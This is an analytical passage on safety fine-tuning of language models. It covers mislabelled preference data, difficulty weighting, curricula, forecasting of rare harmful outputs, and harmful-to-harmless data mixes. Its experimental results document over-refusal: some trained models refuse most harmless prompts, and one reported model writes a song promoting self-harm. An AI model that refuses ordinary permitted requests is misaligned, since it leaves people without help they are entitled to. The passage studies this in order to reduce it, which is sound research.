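A prompt can also score as difficult because its training example is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found serious problems in two popular sources of safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They used GPT-4o-mini to label both responses in every pair, kept only the pairs with a safe "chosen" response and an unsafe "rejected" one, and released the result as PiKacHHU.

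| | PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful and Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| "Chosen" response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| "Rejected" response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

A developer might misread the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer of two responses, though both may be harmful. In Helpful and Harmless, "rejected" often marks the less helpful response. In one example where a user asks for a senator's home address, the rejected response is a polite refusal, while the chosen one begins "Sure" and asks what the question is.

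Truly inverted pairs, with an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one, appear to be rare in Kumar and colleagues' figures, although their paper describes the PKU labels as "effectively inverted". Based on the shares in the table, inverted pairs make up about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 2% of Helpful and Harmless. Most of the discarded pairs contain two unsafe responses or two safe ones. Training on these pairs can still teach a model to produce a milder harmful answer, or to prefer a helpful tone to a refusal.

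Difficulty weights can greatly increase the influence of a small number of inverted pairs. Suppose 2% of the pairs are inverted and the model already refuses most harmful requests. On an inverted pair, its refusal resembles the "rejected" response, so the margin is negative and the pair looks hard. If all the inverted pairs end up in the hardest tenth of the data and the developer trains only on that tenth, they make up 20% of the training set, ten times their original share.

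Weighting by loss can make this worse as training goes on. Suppose the loss is 2 on every example at first, so the 2% of examples that are wrong get 2% of the total weight. If the loss on the correct examples later falls to 0.1, while the loss on the wrong ones rises to 4 because the model has learned to refuse, the wrong examples get 45% of the weight.

With an unaligned model, inverted pairs rank as easy instead, because the model complies and its response resembles the harmful "chosen" one. A developer who trains on easy examples first would then start with the inverted pairs.

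*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the link between high loss and bad data. It covers the case where companies fine-tune a model on data from customers, some of which may pair harmful requests with compliant answers. A model with good safety training has a high loss on those answers, so giving difficult examples more weight would emphasise what the model shouldn't learn. The method instead gives less weight to samples that appear harmful. A developer can't tell from the loss alone whether an example is a useful lesson or a mistake, so somebody has to look at the highest-scoring examples before giving them extra weight.

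### Difficulty, frequency and severity

A difficult prompt may hardly ever occur, and an easy one may cause many failures because it is common.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per million queries | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harmful rate | 1% | 50% |
| Expected failures per million queries | 10 | 0.5 |

B is 50 times as difficult as A, but A causes 20 times as many failures. B matters more only if each of its failures does over 20 times as much harm as one of A's. That is plausible if A produces insults and B produces instructions for a weapon, but not if both produce insults. A's true harmful rate is 1%, so 64 rollouts would show no failures 53% of the time, and the developer might then drop A from training.

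An insult and a weapon recipe each count as one failure in the harmful rate. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out severity and suggest adding it, along with the variety of harmful responses a prompt produces. A reward can include severity if the judge grades how severe the harm is instead of just detecting it.

Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how common failures will be in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of predicting this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One used prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, and the other had the new model write the next response in a representative sample of recent conversations. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample correctly predicted the direction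 of change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The comparison covers fairly few cases, because the set of difficult prompts was available for only nine kinds of content.

Representative samples can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Prompt A's failures, at one in 100,000 queries, are common enough to measure, but Prompt B's, at one in two million, are not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly describes severe behaviours as concentrated where evaluation is weakest. Developers therefore still need deliberately difficult prompts to find failures like B's, and traffic data to decide how much those failures matter.

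### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release, and users may then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict from the developer's sample how bad the worst of the users' prompts will be. The method starts from the elicitation probability p, the probability that a prompt produces a particular behaviour. When that behaviour is any harmful response, p is the true harmful rate.

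Even if no tested prompt has produced a harmful response, some come closer than others, and the highest probabilities in a sample grow as the sample does. To make this growth easier to extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

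$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Among n prompts, about one should belong to the top 1/n, so setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the expected score of the worst prompt:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the threshold probability is 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds, and the developer can multiply by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

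| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p for the worst prompt | 6.91 | 4.61 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| Elicitation probability | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% (forecast) | 12.9% (forecast) |

The same curve helps predict the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) if each prompt gets one response. This chance can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

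To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

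Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because researchers can calculate that without sampling, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test with sampled responses, Jones and colleagues checked each response for a telltale keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence's probability with their own estimates of the harmful rate. Using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, they predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

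The straight line is an assumption about the rarest cases, which have the least data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that it doesn't hold if the scores follow some other common distributions, including the normal. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion covers six.

The forecasts also depend on the tested and later prompts coming from the same distribution. Both experiments ensured this by splitting a single collection of prompts. The assumption may hold well enough for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error in their GPT-5.4 predictions, changes in users' prompts between releases accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. But that result concerns average rates, not the worst prompts, and attackers change their prompts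 on purpose. Rewording a request can raise its failure rate from one in a million to one in five, as the paraphrases showed for Phi-4.

A training set weighted towards difficult prompts deliberately breaks this assumption. If a developer keeps only the hardest 16 of every 1,000 candidates and fits the line to those, the forecast will greatly overstate how often bad prompts occur in use. The developer therefore needs a separate, unweighted sample of prompts for forecasting, and has to score it again after training because the earlier elicitation probabilities were measured on the old model.

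## Should training concentrate on the hardest prompts or start with easy ones?

A developer who has measured the difficulty of prompts can use it to decide which ones to train on or in what order. Two studies from May 2026 seem to support opposite approaches. Gupta and colleagues trained models on the prompts they failed most often, hardest first. Kumar and colleagues used a curriculum, starting with easy examples and gradually adding harder ones. Both groups report large gains in safety, but they started from very different models and measured difficulty differently.

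### Training on the hardest half

Gupta and colleagues trained only on prompts whose 64 rollouts included both harmful and safe responses. This excluded prompts that always got a harmful response, although a stronger model could have written safe targets for them. Only five of the 5,000 prompts always got a harmful response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and eight from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so excluding them had little effect, though it could matter much more for a less safe model.

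For each remaining prompt, the researchers picked one safe rollout at random and used it as the target throughout. They then built five sets for supervised fine-tuning:

- **Hard**: the harmful prompts, sorted from hardest to easiest.
- **Random**: the same prompts in random order.
- **Control**: ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own responses.
- **Hard-Mixed**: the Hard set, alternating with harmless prompts that look adversarial, each paired with a response in which the model didn't refuse.
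- **Random-Mixed**: the Random set, alternating with the same harmless prompts.

They evaluated each model halfway through its set. By then, the Hard run on the 8B model had covered the hardest 1,194 prompts and the Random run a random 1,194. These two sets differ less than the names suggest, because a random half contains about half of the hardest prompts. Judging from the published distribution, the average harmful rate was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in a random half.

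The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak's test prompts and the share of its adversarial-looking harmless prompts that each model refused.

| | 8B: ASR | 8B: harmless refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
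| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

When training included no harmless prompts, both harmful sets nearly eliminated successful attacks but also taught the models to refuse most prompts that looked like attacks. The 8B model's refusals of plain harmless requests also rose, from 4.5% to 32.0% with the Hard set and 35.7% with the Random set. Fine-tuning itself explains only a small part of these increases, since the Control run raised refusals of adversarial-looking prompts by 10 points and hardly changed refusals of plain ones.

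The choice of prompts made a clearer difference when training also included harmless prompts. For both models, training on the hardest half led to fewer successful attacks but more wrongful refusals than training on a random half. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the hardest prompts push a model towards refusing anything that looks like an attack, while a broader selection teaches finer distinctions.

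### Better, or further along the same trade-off?

Training the 8B model on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half lowers the ASR by 2.8 points and raises wrongful refusals by 19.0 points. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, that is nearly seven extra wrongful refusals for each harmful response prevented. Some developers would accept this trade-off, but it isn't evidence that hard prompts are better training material, because a developer could also have lowered the ASR by keeping the random half and adding fewer harmless prompts.

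The results are consistent with a single trade-off curve with diminishing returns, on which Hard-Mixed is simply a more cautious setting than Random-Mixed. For the 8B model, going from the original to Random-Mixed adds 2.1 points of refusals for each point of ASR reduction. This ratio rises to 6.8 between Random-Mixed and Hard-Mixed, and to 14.8 between Hard-Mixed and Random, which has no harmless prompts. For the 3B model, the ratios are 2.9, 4.1 and 10.1.

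The results also give weak support for training on the hardest half. A developer could send each prompt at random to either the Random or the Random-Mixed model and get any combination of ASR and refusal rate on the straight line between the two. At an ASR of 5.1%, this would refuse about 58% of the harmless prompts, compared with 49.0% for Hard-Mixed. But a random half with an intermediate number of harmless prompts might improve on that line just as much, and nobody trained one. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

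Both mixed models had weaker results on a second test set, the adversarial prompts of WildGuardMix. The original 8B model had an ASR of 3.2% on this set and refused 20.2% of the harmless prompts. Hard-Mixed had an ASR of 2.9% but refused 51.2% of the harmless prompts, so safety barely improved while these refusals rose by 31 points. Random-Mixed was worse than the original on both measures, at 4.4% and 39.8%. Both mixtures did lower the ASR of the 3B model on this set, but that model was less safe to begin with.

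### Easy pairs first

Kumar and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusal mechanism had been removed. The training data were about 7,400 pairs from the cleaned PiKacHHU data. They ranked the pairs by the preference alignment margin, by which a pair is easy if the model's own response already resembles the safe one. Their method, Staged-Competence, divides this ranking into three equal stages, from easy to hard.

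Each stage also has an internal curriculum. Let d be a pair's relative rank within the stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. At step t of T, the method draws pairs only from those with d ≤ c(t), where

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

and c₀ is 0.01. The square root makes the pool grow quickly at first and then more slowly. The easiest half of the pairs is available after a quarter of the stage, and 71% after half of it. Kumar and colleagues took this schedule from earlier work on machine translation, where the idea was to give the model more time to absorb harder examples.

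At the end of each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next, which affects how strongly DPO can still change the model. If Δ is the difference s(y_c) − s(y_r) in the DPO loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 at the start of training. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.007 when Δ reaches 50, so the pair then has little effect on the model. Replacing the reference resets Δ to zero and the factor to 0.5. It also lets the model move further from where it began, because DPO now measures distance from the new reference.

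The main baseline, standard DPO, used the same pairs in shuffled order and kept the reference fixed. Across the three models and three safety benchmarks, the average share of harmful responses fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with Staged-Competence. The average attack success rate over five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Most of the gain on the safety benchmarks came from Qwen, whose rate of harmful responses fell by 24.8 points, compared with about 8 points for each of the other two models.

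The benefit extended to kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts, and the share of harmful responses to them fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large for rare categories as for common ones, but the proportional drop was about the same, at roughly three-quarters for both.

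Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or below about 1% for all three models. That looks much better than Gupta and colleagues' result, but XSTest contains plain requests and no harmless prompts that look like elaborate attacks. The models also started with almost no tendency to refuse and remained less safe, with about a fifth of attacks still succeeding. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points relative to standard DPO.

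### How much of the gain comes from the order?

Kumar and colleagues also tested three simpler curricula. Sequential training goes through the pairs in strict order from easy to hard. Sqrt-Competence uses one growing pool of pairs for the whole run. Curri-DPO has three stages of increasing difficulty and replaces the reference model after each, but shuffles the pairs within a stage. The table shows the published results averaged over the three models. Its last column covers the two attacks that were tested on all five methods. One supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and the other adds a machine-optimised string to the prompt.

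| | Order | Reference model | Harmful responses | ASR, two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | Fixed | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Strict | Fixed | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Updated | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool in each | Updated | 9.9% | 15.7% |

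The growing pool seems to matter most. Adding it lowers harmful responses by 9.6 points for standard DPO and 9.2 for Curri-DPO. Adding stages with reference updates lowers them by only 4.4 points for standard DPO and 4.0 for Sqrt-Competence. These smaller gains may not come from the updates, because adding stages also changes the training order. Even without reference updates, sequential training gets nearly the same improvement as Curri-DPO. Separating the two effects would require a run that updates the reference after each of three shuffled stages, which Kumar and colleagues didn't include.

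It is odd that the growing pool helps more than a strict order, since the strict order is the purer curriculum. One possible reason is that the growing pool also changes the weights. A pair with rank d becomes available after about a fraction d² of the stage, and its chance of being drawn is then inversely proportional to the size of the pool. Writing τ for t/T and ignoring the tiny c₀, the pair's expected weight is

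$$w(d) = \int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pair therefore counts twice as much as it would in a shuffled run, the middle pair counts the same, and the hardest counts for almost nothing. In Sqrt-Competence, the hardest quarter of the data gets only 6% of the draws. A method that appears to change only the order of the examples thus nearly discards the hardest ones.

The weights can't fully explain the results. In Staged-Competence, each stage has its own pool, so the hardest quarter of the data gets about 19% of the draws. That is three times its share in Sqrt-Competence, yet the results are better. The pattern also differs between models. On Llama, strict ordering left fewer harmful responses than the single growing pool (16.5% versus 18.3%), but on Qwen it left far more (34.5% versus 18.8%).

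General preference training provides better evidence on the separate effects. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO, which used four rated responses per prompt. The best response was always the chosen one, while the rejected response was the worst in the first stage, the third-best in the second and the second-best in the third. Difficulty here means how similar the two responses are, so every prompt appears in all three stages.

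With the stages unchanged, updating the reference model raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by about five points on each of three test sets, for example from 81.6% to 87.1% on the WizardLM questions. In a separate experiment on a 13B model, Pattnaik and colleagues kept the updates but reversed the order of the stages. The win rate on the same questions fell from 76.1% to 70.6%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO on the easiest pairs alone. Both the order and the updates seem to help in this setting, though the test sets are small and one has only 80 questions.

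This is weaker evidence about safety. Curri-DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on a set of jailbreak prompts (69.0% against 59.4%), but a win only means that a judge preferred the response to the starting model's. In one published example, the Curri-DPO model warns against self-harm and then writes the requested song promoting it.

### When hard prompts don't help

Research on general preference training gives more reason to doubt the value of hard examples. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn from their own responses. A model writes five responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and the worst. The researchers measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses. They trained models on either the hardest quarter of about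 61,000 prompts or an equal number of easier ones. They then compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, correcting for answer length.

| Win rate | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised fine-tuning only) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

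The hardest prompts improved every model, but they helped the two weaker models less than easier prompts did. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to model capacity. However, the Tulu and Llama models are the same size and come from the same base model, so they differ only in their later training.

Ordering the prompts from easy to hard didn't help Tulu. Its win rate was 33.8%, compared with 34.4% in random order. Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised the win rate to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. The benefit may be somewhat overstated, because 30% was the best of several cutoffs tested on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gain was only 0.6 points.

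Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, using a different measure of difficulty. They trained models on half of a preference dataset and classed as difficult the pairs in the other half that had the highest DPO loss. Four models did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs, and sorting those pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which is more direct evidence for the role of capacity.

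Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, since mislabelled pairs also have a high loss. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance didn't recover. This test only rules out that most of these labels were inverted, because if a fifth of them were wrong, swapping them all would make four-fifths wrong.

The order of training data can matter in pretraining. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a control experiment in which the researchers took the data that a curriculum had used up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled data did better than a fully random sample but worse than the same data in its original order, so the curriculum's benefit came from both selection and ordering.

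### Why these findings can coexist

The models in the two safety studies failed at very different rates. Gupta and colleagues used a safety-trained model, which had often failed an easy prompt only once in 64 attempts, leaving little room for improvement. Kumar and colleagues used models that gave harmful responses to most requests, so training on even easy examples could improve them. A prompt with a harmful rate of 38%, the average in the hardest half of Gupta and colleagues' prompts, might well have counted as easy for Kumar and colleagues. Both approaches may therefore favour prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

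A curriculum doesn't seem to harm a model that already has safety training. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on the original, safety-trained versions of their models, Staged-Competence did at least as well as standard DPO on every benchmark. The largest change was on SORRY-Bench, where Llama's harmful responses fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The models had little room for improvement, and these were single runs with no figures for over-refusal.

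The word "hard" also has different meanings. A high harmful rate means the model often fails, but the training target is a safe response that the model wrote itself. A negative margin means the model's response resembles the unsafe example, and the safe example may come from somebody else and be unlike anything the model would write. A low average reward can mean the model doesn't know enough to answer well. This last kind of difficulty is a poor analogy for safety, because models can already refuse requests before safety training. A weaker model may be less able to tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, which would explain why the 3B model in the first study refused more harmless prompts than the 8B model after the same kind of training.

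In single runs on three sizes of Qwen3, Kumar and colleagues found that the Staged-Competence curriculum helped larger models more. It lowered harmful responses by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. These results don't fit neatly with the claim about capacity either. If a curriculum mainly spared weak models from examples beyond their ability, it should help small models most.

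The loss function may account for some of the disagreement about hard examples. Gupta and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, while the studies in which hard examples did badly used DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that difficult pairs, which developers often filter out of preference training, can still be useful when a model trains on them with a supervised loss. When the two responses in a pair are similar, DPO has little difference to learn from, but the better response can still be a good one to imitate.

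Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer a more general explanation for why no order always wins. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss L_i on examples of difficulty i. After a small training step of size η on examples of difficulty j, the loss on difficulty i changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i^{\top} g_j$$

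Practice at one difficulty level helps at the other if the product of the two gradients is positive, and hurts if it is negative. An easy-to-hard order ends with the hardest examples, so it works well only if training on them also maintains performance on the easier ones. In experiments by Ding and Ye, this held for Sudoku puzzles, where the curriculum scored 20.5% and random order 16.4%. Training on hard programming problems helped much less with easy ones, and there the curriculum scored 58.0% and random order 60.7%.

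The same calculation could be useful in safety training, though neither safety study did it. A developer could use hard harmful prompts as j and easier harmful prompts as i to check whether the easier ones can be left out. If i were instead harmless prompts that look adversarial, a negative product would suggest that the training is about to cause over-refusal.

### An experiment that would decide

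A decisive experiment would compare selecting prompts by difficulty with ordering them by difficulty, using the same data, loss and measure of difficulty. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) shows how to test ordering. It fine-tunes models for mathematics on a fixed dataset in random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order, with the same objective and training budget. For safety, the developer would need two versions of one model, the instruction-tuned original and a copy with its refusal mechanism removed, and would score every prompt by how often each version responds harmfully.

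The developer would then train both versions on the hardest half, the easiest half and a random half of the prompts, using each of the three orders. The developer would also need to repeat each run with several amounts of harmless adversarial-looking prompts to get a curve of ASR against over-refusal for each selection. If training on the hardest half gives a lower ASR than training on a random half at the same rate of over-refusal, hard prompts are better training material. If the curves coincide, a developer can get the same result by changing the number of harmless prompts, and measuring difficulty with 64 rollouts per prompt is a waste of money.

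Staged-Competence needs two further controls. One would keep the three stages and their reference updates but shuffle the pairs within each stage, drawing each pair with the weight 2(1 − d) that the growing pool gives it. If this performed as well as the full method, introducing harder pairs gradually within a stage would be unnecessary. The other would update the reference on the same schedule but train on fully shuffled data, which would show what the updates achieve without any curriculum. Each control needs several training runs, because standard DPO's results on Qwen had a standard deviation of about 10 points across three runs on one benchmark.

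## How many harmless prompts should accompany the harmful ones?

Recent training recipes range from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts to about 60 other examples for every safety-related one. The best mix depends on the model, the kind of harmless prompts and how the training responses are written.

### Refusing everything, and refusing by keyword

If every training prompt is harmful, refusing is always correct, and a model can quickly learn to refuse everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models fine-tuned only on refusals refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two did by step 30.

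Training on ordinary harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, penalizes a model for refusing everything. But the model can still learn to refuse any request containing an alarming word, which is nearly as crude. Ordinary requests rarely contain such words, so training on them rarely penalizes this rule. The rule fails on borderline prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

Suppose a model judges requests only by whether they contain the word "kill", and both kinds of error are equally costly. If λ is the harmful share of the training prompts, the model does best to refuse requests with that word when

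$$\lambda\,P(\text{word} \mid \text{harmful}) > (1-\lambda)\,P(\text{word} \mid \text{harmless})$$

If the word appears in 5% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, refusing every prompt that contains it remains the better policy until there are 50 ordinary prompts for every harmful one. If half of the harmless prompts are borderline and 5% of those contain the word, about two harmless prompts per harmful one are enough to change that. The word is then a poor predictor of harm, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to use the rest of the sentence.

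The WildJailbreak experiments fit this account. With general instructions alone, the model refused many harmless requests that looked adversarial, and adding such requests to the training set nearly eliminated these refusals. The equal mix that Gupta and colleagues used had a similar but weaker effect.

The inequality also shows that when a developer changes only the ratio, a larger λ makes the model refuse on weaker evidence of harm, which lowers the ASR and raises over-refusal. This doesn't necessarily make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

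### Mixes that developers have used

Meta dealt with this trade-off in 2024 when it trained Llama 3. It measured a violation rate, the share of responses that broke its safety policy, and a false refusal rate on borderline prompts, one of which asked how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Meta tried different mixes of safety and helpfulness data on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become comparably safe, and its two error rates were harder to balance. Meta attributed this to the larger model's ability to distinguish adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Meta also used more borderline prompts in the most difficult risk areas and tailored the mix to each model size, but it did not report the shares.

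Some newer recipes do give figures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), safety-related examples, including plain harmful requests, adversarial ones and borderline ones, made up 1.6% of the data in a supervised fine-tuning stage for alignment and safety. The developers built the set in rounds. In each round, they trained a model, looked for prompts that it answered harmfully or wrongly refused, and added those to the next round's data. The balance between harmful and borderline prompts therefore depended partly on which errors the model was still making.

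*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) gives a more detailed account of an openly released Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's safety stage used 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The researchers reached this mix in three attempts, which they tested on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

| Attempt | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
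|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| Second | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| Final | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Adding 1,500 general examples prevented nine wrongful refusals, and adding 135 helpful answers prevented four more. The second change prevented about five times as many refusals per example, probably because it gave extra weight to a kind of request that the model still refused, such as questions about how to help a friend in crisis. On larger test sets, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

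Menezes and colleagues then varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%, keeping the refusals and helpful answers fixed. The model wrongly refused 11 of the 34 harmless prompts at 10%, two at 50% and four at 60%. They recommend a share of about 40%, but the results near the optimum differ by only one or two prompts. Reliably telling an over-refusal rate of 6% from one of 12% would take about 360 harmless test prompts per mix. The amount of training also grew with the general data, from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the ratio.

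Published ratios are hard to compare because they depend on which training stages the developer counts. Refusals made up 44% of the examples in Manacá's safety stage, but only about 0.5% when the 291,223 instruction examples from the earlier stage are included. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones, and one reinforcement learning stage in *ReSI* (2026) uses 2,244 harmful and 2,244 harmless prompts. These equal mixes describe single stages, so they may be compatible with Beam's 1.6%.

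Different models can need different ratios, even within one study. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, the model ALLaM did well with 95% harmless examples and 5% refusals. It refused 17.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 28.1% under a 70/30 mix, and still refused 92.4% of harmful ones, compared with 94.7%. Another model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts with the same 95/5 mix. The study didn't give every mix the same amount of training, so these figures are only a rough guide to each model's best ratio.

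### Varying the share in reinforcement learning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, the July 2025 paper whose early runs on harmful prompts alone collapsed into short refusals, tested the ratio more systematically. Its method, TARS, teaches a model to reason about a request before answering. The researchers lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. They compared five mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, always dividing the harmless ones equally between ordinary and borderline prompts.

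| Harmful share | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 900 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Borderline prompts | 900 | 700 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Minimum average reward for refusing everything | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The reward explains the last row. On a harmful prompt, a correctly formatted response gets a reward of 1 if a moderation tool gives it a harm score below 0.1 in every category, so any correctly formatted refusal gets the full reward. On a harmless prompt, a separate model scores helpfulness between 0 and 1. If 90% of prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything therefore gets at least 0.9 on average, and learning to answer the harmless prompts can add at most 0.1.

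Of the five models, the one trained with 10% harmful prompts was the most compliant and the one trained with 90% was the least. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer against four kinds of attack, but it also made the model refuse more of XSTest's harmless prompts and shortened its reasoning. No share gave both the best safety and the fewest refusals of harmless prompts.

Including borderline prompts improved the trade-off itself. Without them, the models refused more but were no safer, and this was clear when 50%, 70% or 90% of the prompts were harmful. At the same safety level, models trained with TARS also refused less than those trained with reinforcement learning without reasoning. Applying the helpfulness reward to harmful prompts, instead of adding harmless prompts, gave a similar trade-off but a narrower range of outcomes to choose from.

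The share of harmful prompts made little difference to safety when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning or DPO on the same prompts. This is surprising, since the share had a large effect in the Arabic and Portuguese fine-tuning experiments. The training responses may explain the difference. The TARS researchers fine-tuned their model on varied answers that DeepSeek-R1 produced by reasoning, which give a model less opportunity to learn one stock refusal for everything.

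### When extra safety data raises the attack success rate

The mix also matters when a company fine-tunes a finished model for its own task, because fine-tuning often weakens refusals. A common remedy is to add safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested this remedy on three models and seven tasks, including mathematics, translation and medical questions. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the ASR averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

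| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by topic | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
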